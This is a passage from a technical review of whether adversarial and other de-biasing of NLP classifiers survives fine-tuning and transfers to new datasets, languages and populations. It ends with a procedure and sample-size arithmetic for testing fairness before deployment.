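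If $\phi$ and its gradient both start small, the word has little influence at first and gains more only slowly. They tracked both quantities during fine-tuning and found that both stayed small for an encoder trained with explanation regularization.

Their explanation of why the gradient is small is less convincing than their measurements. They argue that the gradients of the task loss and the penalty cancel at the end of source training, so both are small in a good solution. But the gradient of the penalty is $2\alpha\phi\nabla\phi$, which is zero whenever $\phi$ is zero, however large $\nabla\phi$ is. A word could therefore have no influence at the end of source training and regain it within a few steps.

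These measurements cover only explanation regularization. An adversary acts on the whole representation rather than penalising the importance of particular words, so the same explanation may not apply. A direct test would train new attackers on the encoder before, during and after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues report no attacker results, so it is unknown whether their adversarially trained encoder still hid dialect after fine-tuning on DWMW17.

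### The influence of the target data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, argue that the fine-tuning data matter far more than the encoder's earlier bias. They also used RoBERTa, on two tasks: predicting occupations from biographies without pronouns, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the encoder without using an adversary, by adding random noise to its word vectors, replacing all its weights with random ones, or projecting out directions associated with bias.

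The classifiers' biases hardly changed. After fine-tuning, men's biographies were still about 1.3 times as likely as women's to be correctly classified as surgeons', no matter how strongly Steed and colleagues applied the projection. In their regression across occupations, a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. Reducing the encoder's bias by as much as the projection had reduced it for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

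The encoder had a larger effect in toxicity classification. A classifier built on pretrained RoBERTa labelled a comment consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. Removing all comments with such terms from the fine-tuning data barely changed the classifier's pattern of bias, but eliminated the pattern in a network without pretraining. Some associations from pretraining evidently survive fine-tuning when the new dataset contains nothing that would change them.

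These findings are consistent with those of Jin and colleagues. Steed and colleagues say their results "tend to corroborate" the earlier paper, because both show that fine-tuning can overwrite biases the model already has. The interventions also differ, since Jin and colleagues trained the encoder on a related task with labels, while Steed and colleagues altered the word vectors or weights of a general-purpose model. Adversarial transfer also had only a small effect, reducing the share of harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged from 21.2% with direct training to 18.8%. Most of the bias therefore remained, as one would expect if it came mainly from the target data.

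The two papers' results agree closely on the biographies, which both used. Jin and colleagues de-biased an encoder on half of the biographies and fine-tuned it on the other half. The average gap in true positive rate between men and women was 13.8 points with direct training, 12.6 after ordinary transfer and 12.0 after adversarial transfer. An adversary trained on the target half reduced the gap to 9.6. De-biasing only on the source half lost most of the reduction the adversary could achieve, even though the two halves had the same distribution.

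Steed and colleagues also report that balancing the genders within each occupation had little effect, which seems to contradict the benchmark results for balanced training. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.94 between the occupations' biases with and without balancing. Correlation is a poor test of this, because it would be exactly 1 even if balancing halved every occupation's bias. The benchmark experiments also kept the encoder frozen and almost certainly left the pronouns in.

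Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the design with BERT and got similar results, including for balancing. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she". With the pretrained model, bias fell for every occupation. Editing the target data is a natural remedy if those data cause most of the bias, but it only works when the developer can find the words responsible.

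### Larger language models

Recent tests on larger models have replaced the adversary with other methods. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) de-biased Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3 Mini. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" equal probability on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from three sets of personal records written out as text. They either froze each model and put a logistic regression on top, or fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights.

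The difference in probability between the two answers fell by 85% to 93%. Fairness on the new tasks improved in most comparisons, including 23 of 27 with fine-tuning, but by much less. On the employment and income data, the average equalized-odds gap fell by 5% to 8%, from 28.6 to 27.2 points with frozen models and from 31.1 to 28.7 with fine-tuned ones. On the smaller credit dataset the results were erratic, and the gap for fine-tuned Llama rose from 13 to 24 points. Removing nearly all of a bias from the general model therefore removed little of it from the decisions, which is close to what Steed and colleagues found with RoBERTa.

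Their conclusion may not hold for a model that a developer adapts by prompting. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation for a male pronoun than for a female one. The pattern across occupations was nearly the same before and after prompting, with correlations of at least 0.94. Prompting does not change the weights, so a new dataset cannot overwrite what the model has learned.

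However, the size of the bias changed. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the question was put as a prompt, although the correlation remained high. The study didn't de-bias any model's weights, so it doesn't show that doing so first would make prompted decisions fairer.

### Removable de-biasing modules

Another way to preserve de-biasing is to store it in a small set of separate weights, so that fine-tuning the rest of the model can't overwrite it. Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) tried this with BERT in *PEFTDebias*. They trained several types of module, including adapters (small layers inserted into the network), on text in which they had swapped words such as "he" and "she". They then froze each module and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the new task.

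When the module and the classifier were trained on the same dataset, the best module reduced the gap in true positive rate on the biographies from 13.1 to 12.0 points. On Gab, it roughly halved the disparity in false positives. The benefit mostly disappeared on new datasets. When the modules were trained on Gab and the classifier was fine-tuned on another hate-speech dataset, the disparity was between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 0.34 for ordinary fine-tuning.

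The exception was a module made of learned vectors added to the input. Agarwal and colleagues trained it on the biographies and then fine-tuned the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of gender stereotypes where the unbiased answer is always "neutral", the share of neutral answers rose from 2% to 21%. The other modules did not improve results on this test.

In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) trained removable modules against adversaries. A module is a sparse set of changes $\delta$ to the encoder's weights $\theta$, so the user can run the model with the original weights $\theta$ or the de-biased weights $\theta + \delta$. Each module changes at most 1% of BERT's weights. Training uses a task loss, an adversary's loss and a penalty on the number of changed weights.

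The modules hid group information about as well as adversarial training of the whole encoder, and sometimes better. On the biographies, an attacker predicted gender with 67.2% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, 56.9% after adversarial training and 53.7% with a module trained alongside the classifier. Modules for different attributes can also be combined. On the PAN16 tweets, adding separately trained modules for gender and age reduced the attacker's accuracy from 70.4% to 52.8% for gender and from 53.6% to 30.2% for age, where chance was 20%.

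Hauzenberger and colleagues measured leakage but not error rates, and tested each module only on the dataset that supplied its training texts. They warn that a module may work less well in other domains. A module may also not suit a new task, because $\delta$ corrects one particular set of weights $\theta$, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

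## Transfer experiments: a finished classifier applied to new populations and languages

A forum that has no group labels of its own might install a toxicity filter that someone else de-biased on tweets, and use it without further training. The forum's users may write differently from anyone in the data used to train the adversary.

### The comparison that isolates transfer

A clean test needs two classifiers and two test sets. The classifiers train on the same source data in the same way, except that only one has an adversary. The researcher then measures the gap between groups for both classifiers, on the source and on the target, without moving the decision threshold. Here are some made-up TPR gaps, in percentage points:

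| Training | Gap on the source | Gap on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 15 |
| Adversarial | 8 | 13 |

The adversary narrows the gap by 12 points on the source and by 2 on the target, so a sixth of the gain carries over. Someone who tested only the adversarial classifier would see the gap grow from 8 points on the source to 13 on the target, and might conclude that de-biasing does harm on new data. If they tested both classifiers but only on the target, they would see a small benefit and miss that it was much larger on the source.

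The ordinary classifier's result on the target also matters because that classifier may have little bias there to correct. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) gives an example from heart scans. Oversampling narrowed the gap between groups on the original data but not on an external dataset, where the ordinary model had no significant gap.

Splitting any change in the gap by group also helps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* for a classifier that identifies chest X-rays with no sign of disease. When they moved it from a Stanford dataset to one from Boston, the share of ill patients it labelled healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The classifier got worse for both groups, but much more so for women, so the gap grew from almost nothing to 3.2 points.

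### Tweets, lyrics and subtitles

Xia and colleagues' hate-speech experiment comes closest to this design on text, because they ran both classifiers on 20,000 AAE tweets from outside the training data. With FDCL18 as the training data, the adversary cut the false positive rate for abusive language by 16% on that dataset's AAE tweets and by 13% on the outside tweets, so most of the gain carried over. With DWMW17 as the training data, the rate rose on both sets of tweets. The false positive rates for hate speech moved in the same directions.

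In this experiment, the source result predicted the direction of the target result, but the rates cover only African American English and all the data come from Twitter. Xia and colleagues assumed that the 20,000 tweets are harmless. To check this, they searched for 20 hate-speech words, which appeared in about 2% of these tweets and about 20% of those in the hate-speech datasets.

Li and colleagues pretrained a part-of-speech tagger on general web text, then trained it on 600 sentences from TrustPilot reviews, with adversaries that tried to predict the reviewer's gender and age. In ten-fold cross-validation on the reviews, the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 1.5 to 0.3 points, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.2 to 0.1. If the sentences average 15 words, the age gap has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the improvement for age is plausible but not certain.

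They then applied the taggers unchanged to three kinds of AAE text. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 80.5% on song lyrics, from 81.4% to 85.8% on subtitles and from 59.9% to 65.4% on tweets.

These are large accuracy gains for a group whose writing taggers often label poorly. On the reviews, the adversaries added only about one point, so the accuracy gap between the reviews and the AAE texts shrank from about 19 points to 15, although the two differ in genre as well as dialect. Li and colleagues had no gender or age labels for the AAE texts, so they could not measure whether the tagger stayed fair on the attributes it was trained to hide.

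It's also unclear why hiding gender and age should help with dialect. Li and colleagues suggest that the adversarial loss acts as a regulariser, discouraging the tagger from fitting quirks of a small training set. Training the adversary on shuffled gender and age labels would test this.

### Other tests on text

A classifier's racial bias can carry over to new tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) trained a classifier, without de-biasing, on each of five Twitter datasets and ran them all on Blodgett and colleagues' tweets. Every classifier flagged tweets in African American English significantly more often than tweets in Standard American English. The difference was usually smaller among tweets containing the same keyword, but it persisted.

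*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) ran a similar test on classifiers de-biased by non-adversarial methods. The test tweets came from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race. The classifier whose dialect bias had fallen most on the source data still flagged tweets by Black and white authors at very different rates. The tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison can't separate errors from correct decisions.

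*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) created an artificial link between toxicity and the label "female" in a set of online comments, then tested classifiers on comments without the link. The more independent the representations were of that label, the less accuracy the classifiers lost. This supports the idea behind adversarial de-biasing, but the method used a dependence penalty rather than an adversary, and the result is about accuracy, not a gap between groups.

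*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* retrained classifiers with each de-biasing method on two collections of comments, Jigsaw and Civil Comments. On Jigsaw, causal debiasing reduced religious bias in every model but gender bias in none. On Civil Comments, it reduced gender bias in every model but religious bias in only one. If a method's effect can reverse after retraining on similar data, there is little reason to expect a finished classifier to stay fair on new data without retraining.

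Work on other kinds of text also lacks tests of a finished classifier on new populations. In hiring, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used a single set of synthetic CVs. In clinical text, Liu and colleagues measured how much information about race a summarisation model leaked, but leakage is little guide to errors at another hospital. Leteno and colleagues applied a gender predictor across datasets, and Barrett and colleagues did the same with attackers, but neither group applied a finished classifier to new data.

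The direct evidence on text appears to consist of two experiments, one by Li and colleagues and one by Xia and colleagues. Both tested finished models, trained with and without an adversary, on new texts, but neither measured the gap between groups on those texts.

### TED talks in four languages

Repeating adversarial training in several languages shows how much its success depends on the text. In *Disentangling Document Topic and Author Gender in Multiple Languages*, Dayanik and Padó (2021) collected 1,518 TED talks with volunteer translations into German, Spanish, French and Turkish. Science or technology was the topic of 38% of the talks by women and 50% of those by men, so a classifier could use gender to guess the topic, or vice versa.

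They fine-tuned a BERT-based classifier for each language and task. The topic classifier had an adversary that predicted the speaker's gender, and the gender classifier had one that predicted the topic. The table gives F1 scores, and the gap is the difference in F1 between men's and women's talks, or between the two topics. Each cell shows the result first without the adversary, then with it.

| Language | Topic F1 | Gap between genders | Gender F1 | Gap between topics |
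|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81.2 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 0.4 | 70.8 / 68.0 | 6.0 / 8.4 |
| Spanish | 80.0 / 80.0 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 72.4 / 66.2 | 6.6 / 6.4 |
| French | 81.5 / 80.2 | 3.5 / 2.0 | 82.4 / 82.6 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Turkish | 80.2 / 78.4 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 70.4 / 66.4 | 8.8 / 4.4 |

De-biasing the topic classifier worked well in German, partly in Spanish and French, and hardly at all in Turkish. De-biasing the gender classifier mostly failed. These results are for an adversary weight of 0.2. At weights near 1, the gender classifiers in all four languages fell to an F1 of about 57, no better than always guessing "man".

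Dayanik and Padó attribute the failure to the clues each language offers. French often marks the speaker's gender in the grammar, as in "je suis née" ("I was born", said by a woman), so a classifier can recognise gender without using the topic. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so a Turkish gender classifier relies heavily on topic, and an adversary that removes topic leaves it with almost no clues. The same would happen in any task whose useful clues all predict the protected attribute.

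The explanation fits the pattern, but the smaller changes in the table may be noise. With 476 talks by women and 1,042 by men, a gap between genders has a standard error of at least two points, even if every talk was used for testing. The results in the four languages aren't independent evidence either, because the texts are translations of the same talks.

Dayanik and Padó trained a new classifier and a new adversary for each language, so they repeated the method without moving a classifier from one language to another. A real transfer test would de-bias a multilingual encoder in one language, such as Turkish, and run it on another, such as French. The de-biasing could fail to carry over because French has gendered endings that Turkish lacks, and training against an adversary only on Turkish would not have taught the encoder to hide them.

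### A second adversary that hides the dataset

If a developer has some data from the target, training can use it to make fairness carry over. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, start from a bound on how far the gap can grow. They work with the gap in false positive rates. Let $S_z$ and $T_z$ be the true negatives from group $z$ in the source and the target, such as the harmless tweets in one dialect. Leaving out sampling error,

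$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} \le \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + \tfrac12 d(S_0, T_0) + \tfrac12 d(S_1, T_1)$$

The distance $d$ comes from Leteno and colleagues' bound and is based on how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from source to target. One of the two can be a classifier that always answers "harmless". Another classifier disagrees with it on harmless tweets exactly when it makes a false positive, so no classifier's false positive rate in group $z$ can change by more than $\tfrac12 d(S_z, T_z)$. If that limit is 8 points for AAE and 3 for SAE, the gap in false positive rates can grow by at most 11 points. For equalized odds, the bound adds the same two terms for true positives.

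The bound measures the distance between source and target separately for each group. Ordinary domain adaptation compares the whole source with the whole target, so a small group hardly affects the result. A shift in topics that affects only AAE tweets, like the earlier mix of sport and politics, could therefore have little effect on the overall distance.

With finite samples, the bound has an extra term that makes it useless as a guarantee for text. For a linear classifier on vectors of 300 numbers, with 10,000 texts in each sample, this term is about 6, or 600 percentage points. Reducing it to below 5 points would take about 300 million texts per sample. The bound is more useful as a guide to what training should minimise.

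Schumann and colleagues turn its terms into a training objective. One adversary predicts the protected attribute on the source, as usual. Two further adversaries, one for each group, predict whether an example comes from the source or the target. The encoder minimises

$$L_y - \lambda_{\text{fair}}\, L_z(S_0 \cup S_1) - \lambda_{\text{dom}}\big[L_{\text{dom}}(S_0 \cup T_0) + L_{\text{dom}}(S_1 \cup T_1)\big]$$

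The developer needs a small target sample with both task labels and group labels, because each dataset-predicting adversary trains only on true negatives from one group.

In their experiments, Schumann and colleagues replaced all the adversaries with a penalty on differences between distributions of predictions (MMD), which they found more stable. They used census and criminal records, not text. The source and target came from the same dataset but differed in the sensitive attribute. For example, they used 1,000 people of each gender to seek fairness between white and non-white people, with race labels for only 50 people per group. The table gives the gap in false positive rate on the target, in points, averaged over 30 runs.

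| Data and transfer | Penalty on source | Penalty on target | Both | Both, plus dataset penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender to race | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Census, race to gender | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Criminal records, gender to race | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Criminal records, race to gender | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The dataset penalty gave the smallest gap in all four cases, and in 13 of 16 when larger target samples were included. On the census data, its advantage had disappeared by 1,000 labelled people per group. The figures are probably optimistic, because each is the smallest gap achieved on the target across a range of settings.

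In an artificial example from the same paper, positives lie above negatives for both groups in the source data, but below them for the smaller group in the target data. A classifier trained on the source then has a false positive rate on the target near 0% for the larger group and near 100% for the smaller one. No de-biasing on the source data could reveal this gap in advance.

### What external validation looks like

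Medical researchers more often test a finished model at other sites. In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, with and without an adversary for ethnicity. They trained both networks on patients from Oxford's hospitals, then tested them on later Oxford patients and at three other English hospital trusts. The table gives the standard deviation of each rate across ethnic groups, in percentage points, without and with the adversary.

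| Test site | Spread in true positive rate | Spread in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, later patients | 3.87 / 2.24 | 5.74 / 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 4.90 / 4.80 | 3.61 / 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 9.85 / 9.75 | 5.10 / 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 9.64 / 9.54 | 10.39 / 9.70 |

The adversary reduced the spread in true positive rates by 42% at Oxford and by 1% or 2% elsewhere. Testing only at Oxford would have greatly overstated the benefit. The largest improvement for false positives was in Birmingham.

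Even here, the samples are small. Bedfordshire had 144 patients with COVID-19. Its largest minority group with a stated ethnicity had 71 patients, of whom perhaps nine were infected. With nine infected patients, classifying one of them differently would change the group's true positive rate by 11 points.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues' X-ray study is much larger. They trained 3,456 classifiers on one dataset and tested them on five others. Across 16 combinations of disease and protected attribute, the correlation between fairness on the source and on the external data ranged from 0.98 to −0.50, and it was negative in five. Choosing the classifier with the smallest source gap was therefore unreliable. Choosing the one whose representation revealed least about the patient's group worked better on average, and so did adversarial training. (The reported p-values, some below $10^{-90}$, are too small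 to come from the 42 settings compared, and probably treat bootstrap resamples as independent data.)

That is encouraging for adversarial methods, but it may not hold for text. In the X-ray classifiers, leakage and unfairness rose together, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the cases reported, but Shen and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two on tweets and biographies.

### A test before deployment

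With so little evidence on text, anyone installing a de-biased classifier has to measure its fairness on their own data. A workable procedure is:

1. Fix the classifier, its threshold and the largest acceptable gap before looking at any results. If possible, obtain an ordinary version trained on the same source data.
2. Sample recent texts at random from the stream the classifier will process. Selecting by keyword distorts the sample. The creators of DWMW17 chose tweets containing terms from a list of hate speech, and annotators marked 98% of the AAE tweets among them as toxic.
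3. Ask authors for their group where the law and their consent allow it. A dialect predictor is cheaper, but it tends to find the most strongly marked texts and miss the rest.
4. Have annotators label the texts without seeing the classifier's output. For AAE, they should know the dialect, because Xia and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who receive this information mark fewer harmless tweets as abusive.
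5. Compute true and false positive rates for each group, with confidence intervals from resampling authors.
6. Compare the ordinary and adversarial versions, and check which group's rates changed between source and target. Repeat the whole test when the topics or the users change.

The hardest part is collecting enough labelled texts. A TPR is calculated only from positives, so a large test set can still contain too few of them. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem with false positive rates, which are calculated only from negatives, in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*. Their DWMW17 test set contained 502 AAE tweets, but only 2.5% of them, about 13, were labelled non-toxic, so a single tweet moves the false positive rate by nearly 8 percentage points.

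Suppose the real TPRs are $p_1 = 75\%$ and $p_2 = 70\%$, a gap of $\delta = 0.05$. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}250 \text{ positives}$$

For TPRs of 90% and 85%, about 680 positives per group are enough. If one text in ten is positive, finding 1,250 positives requires labelling 12,500 texts from each group. Several texts by one author also provide less information than the same number by different people. With ten texts per author and a correlation of 0.1 between the errors on them, the number of positives needed rises from 1,250 to about 2,400.

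Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, gives a stricter figure of 11,903 examples across both groups to establish a measured 5-point gap. This figure uses a bound that holds for any sample size and assumes the worst case, the largest possible variance. With miss rates of 25% and 30%, the same formula gives about 3,300. WinoBias, then the largest dataset made for measuring gender bias, had 3,160 examples, enough in the worst case to establish only gaps of 9.75 points or more.

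Comparing the ordinary and adversarial versions can take fewer texts, because both classify the same texts and only those on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of the positives, about 630 positives per group are enough to detect a 5-point difference between their gaps.

Showing that a classifier is fair enough takes more data than showing that it is unfair. With 1,250 positives per group and TPRs near 75%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the measured gap. A measured gap of 3 points would then be consistent with a true gap anywhere from zero to 6.5 points. The measured gap would have to be below 1.5 points to rule out a true gap of 5 points.
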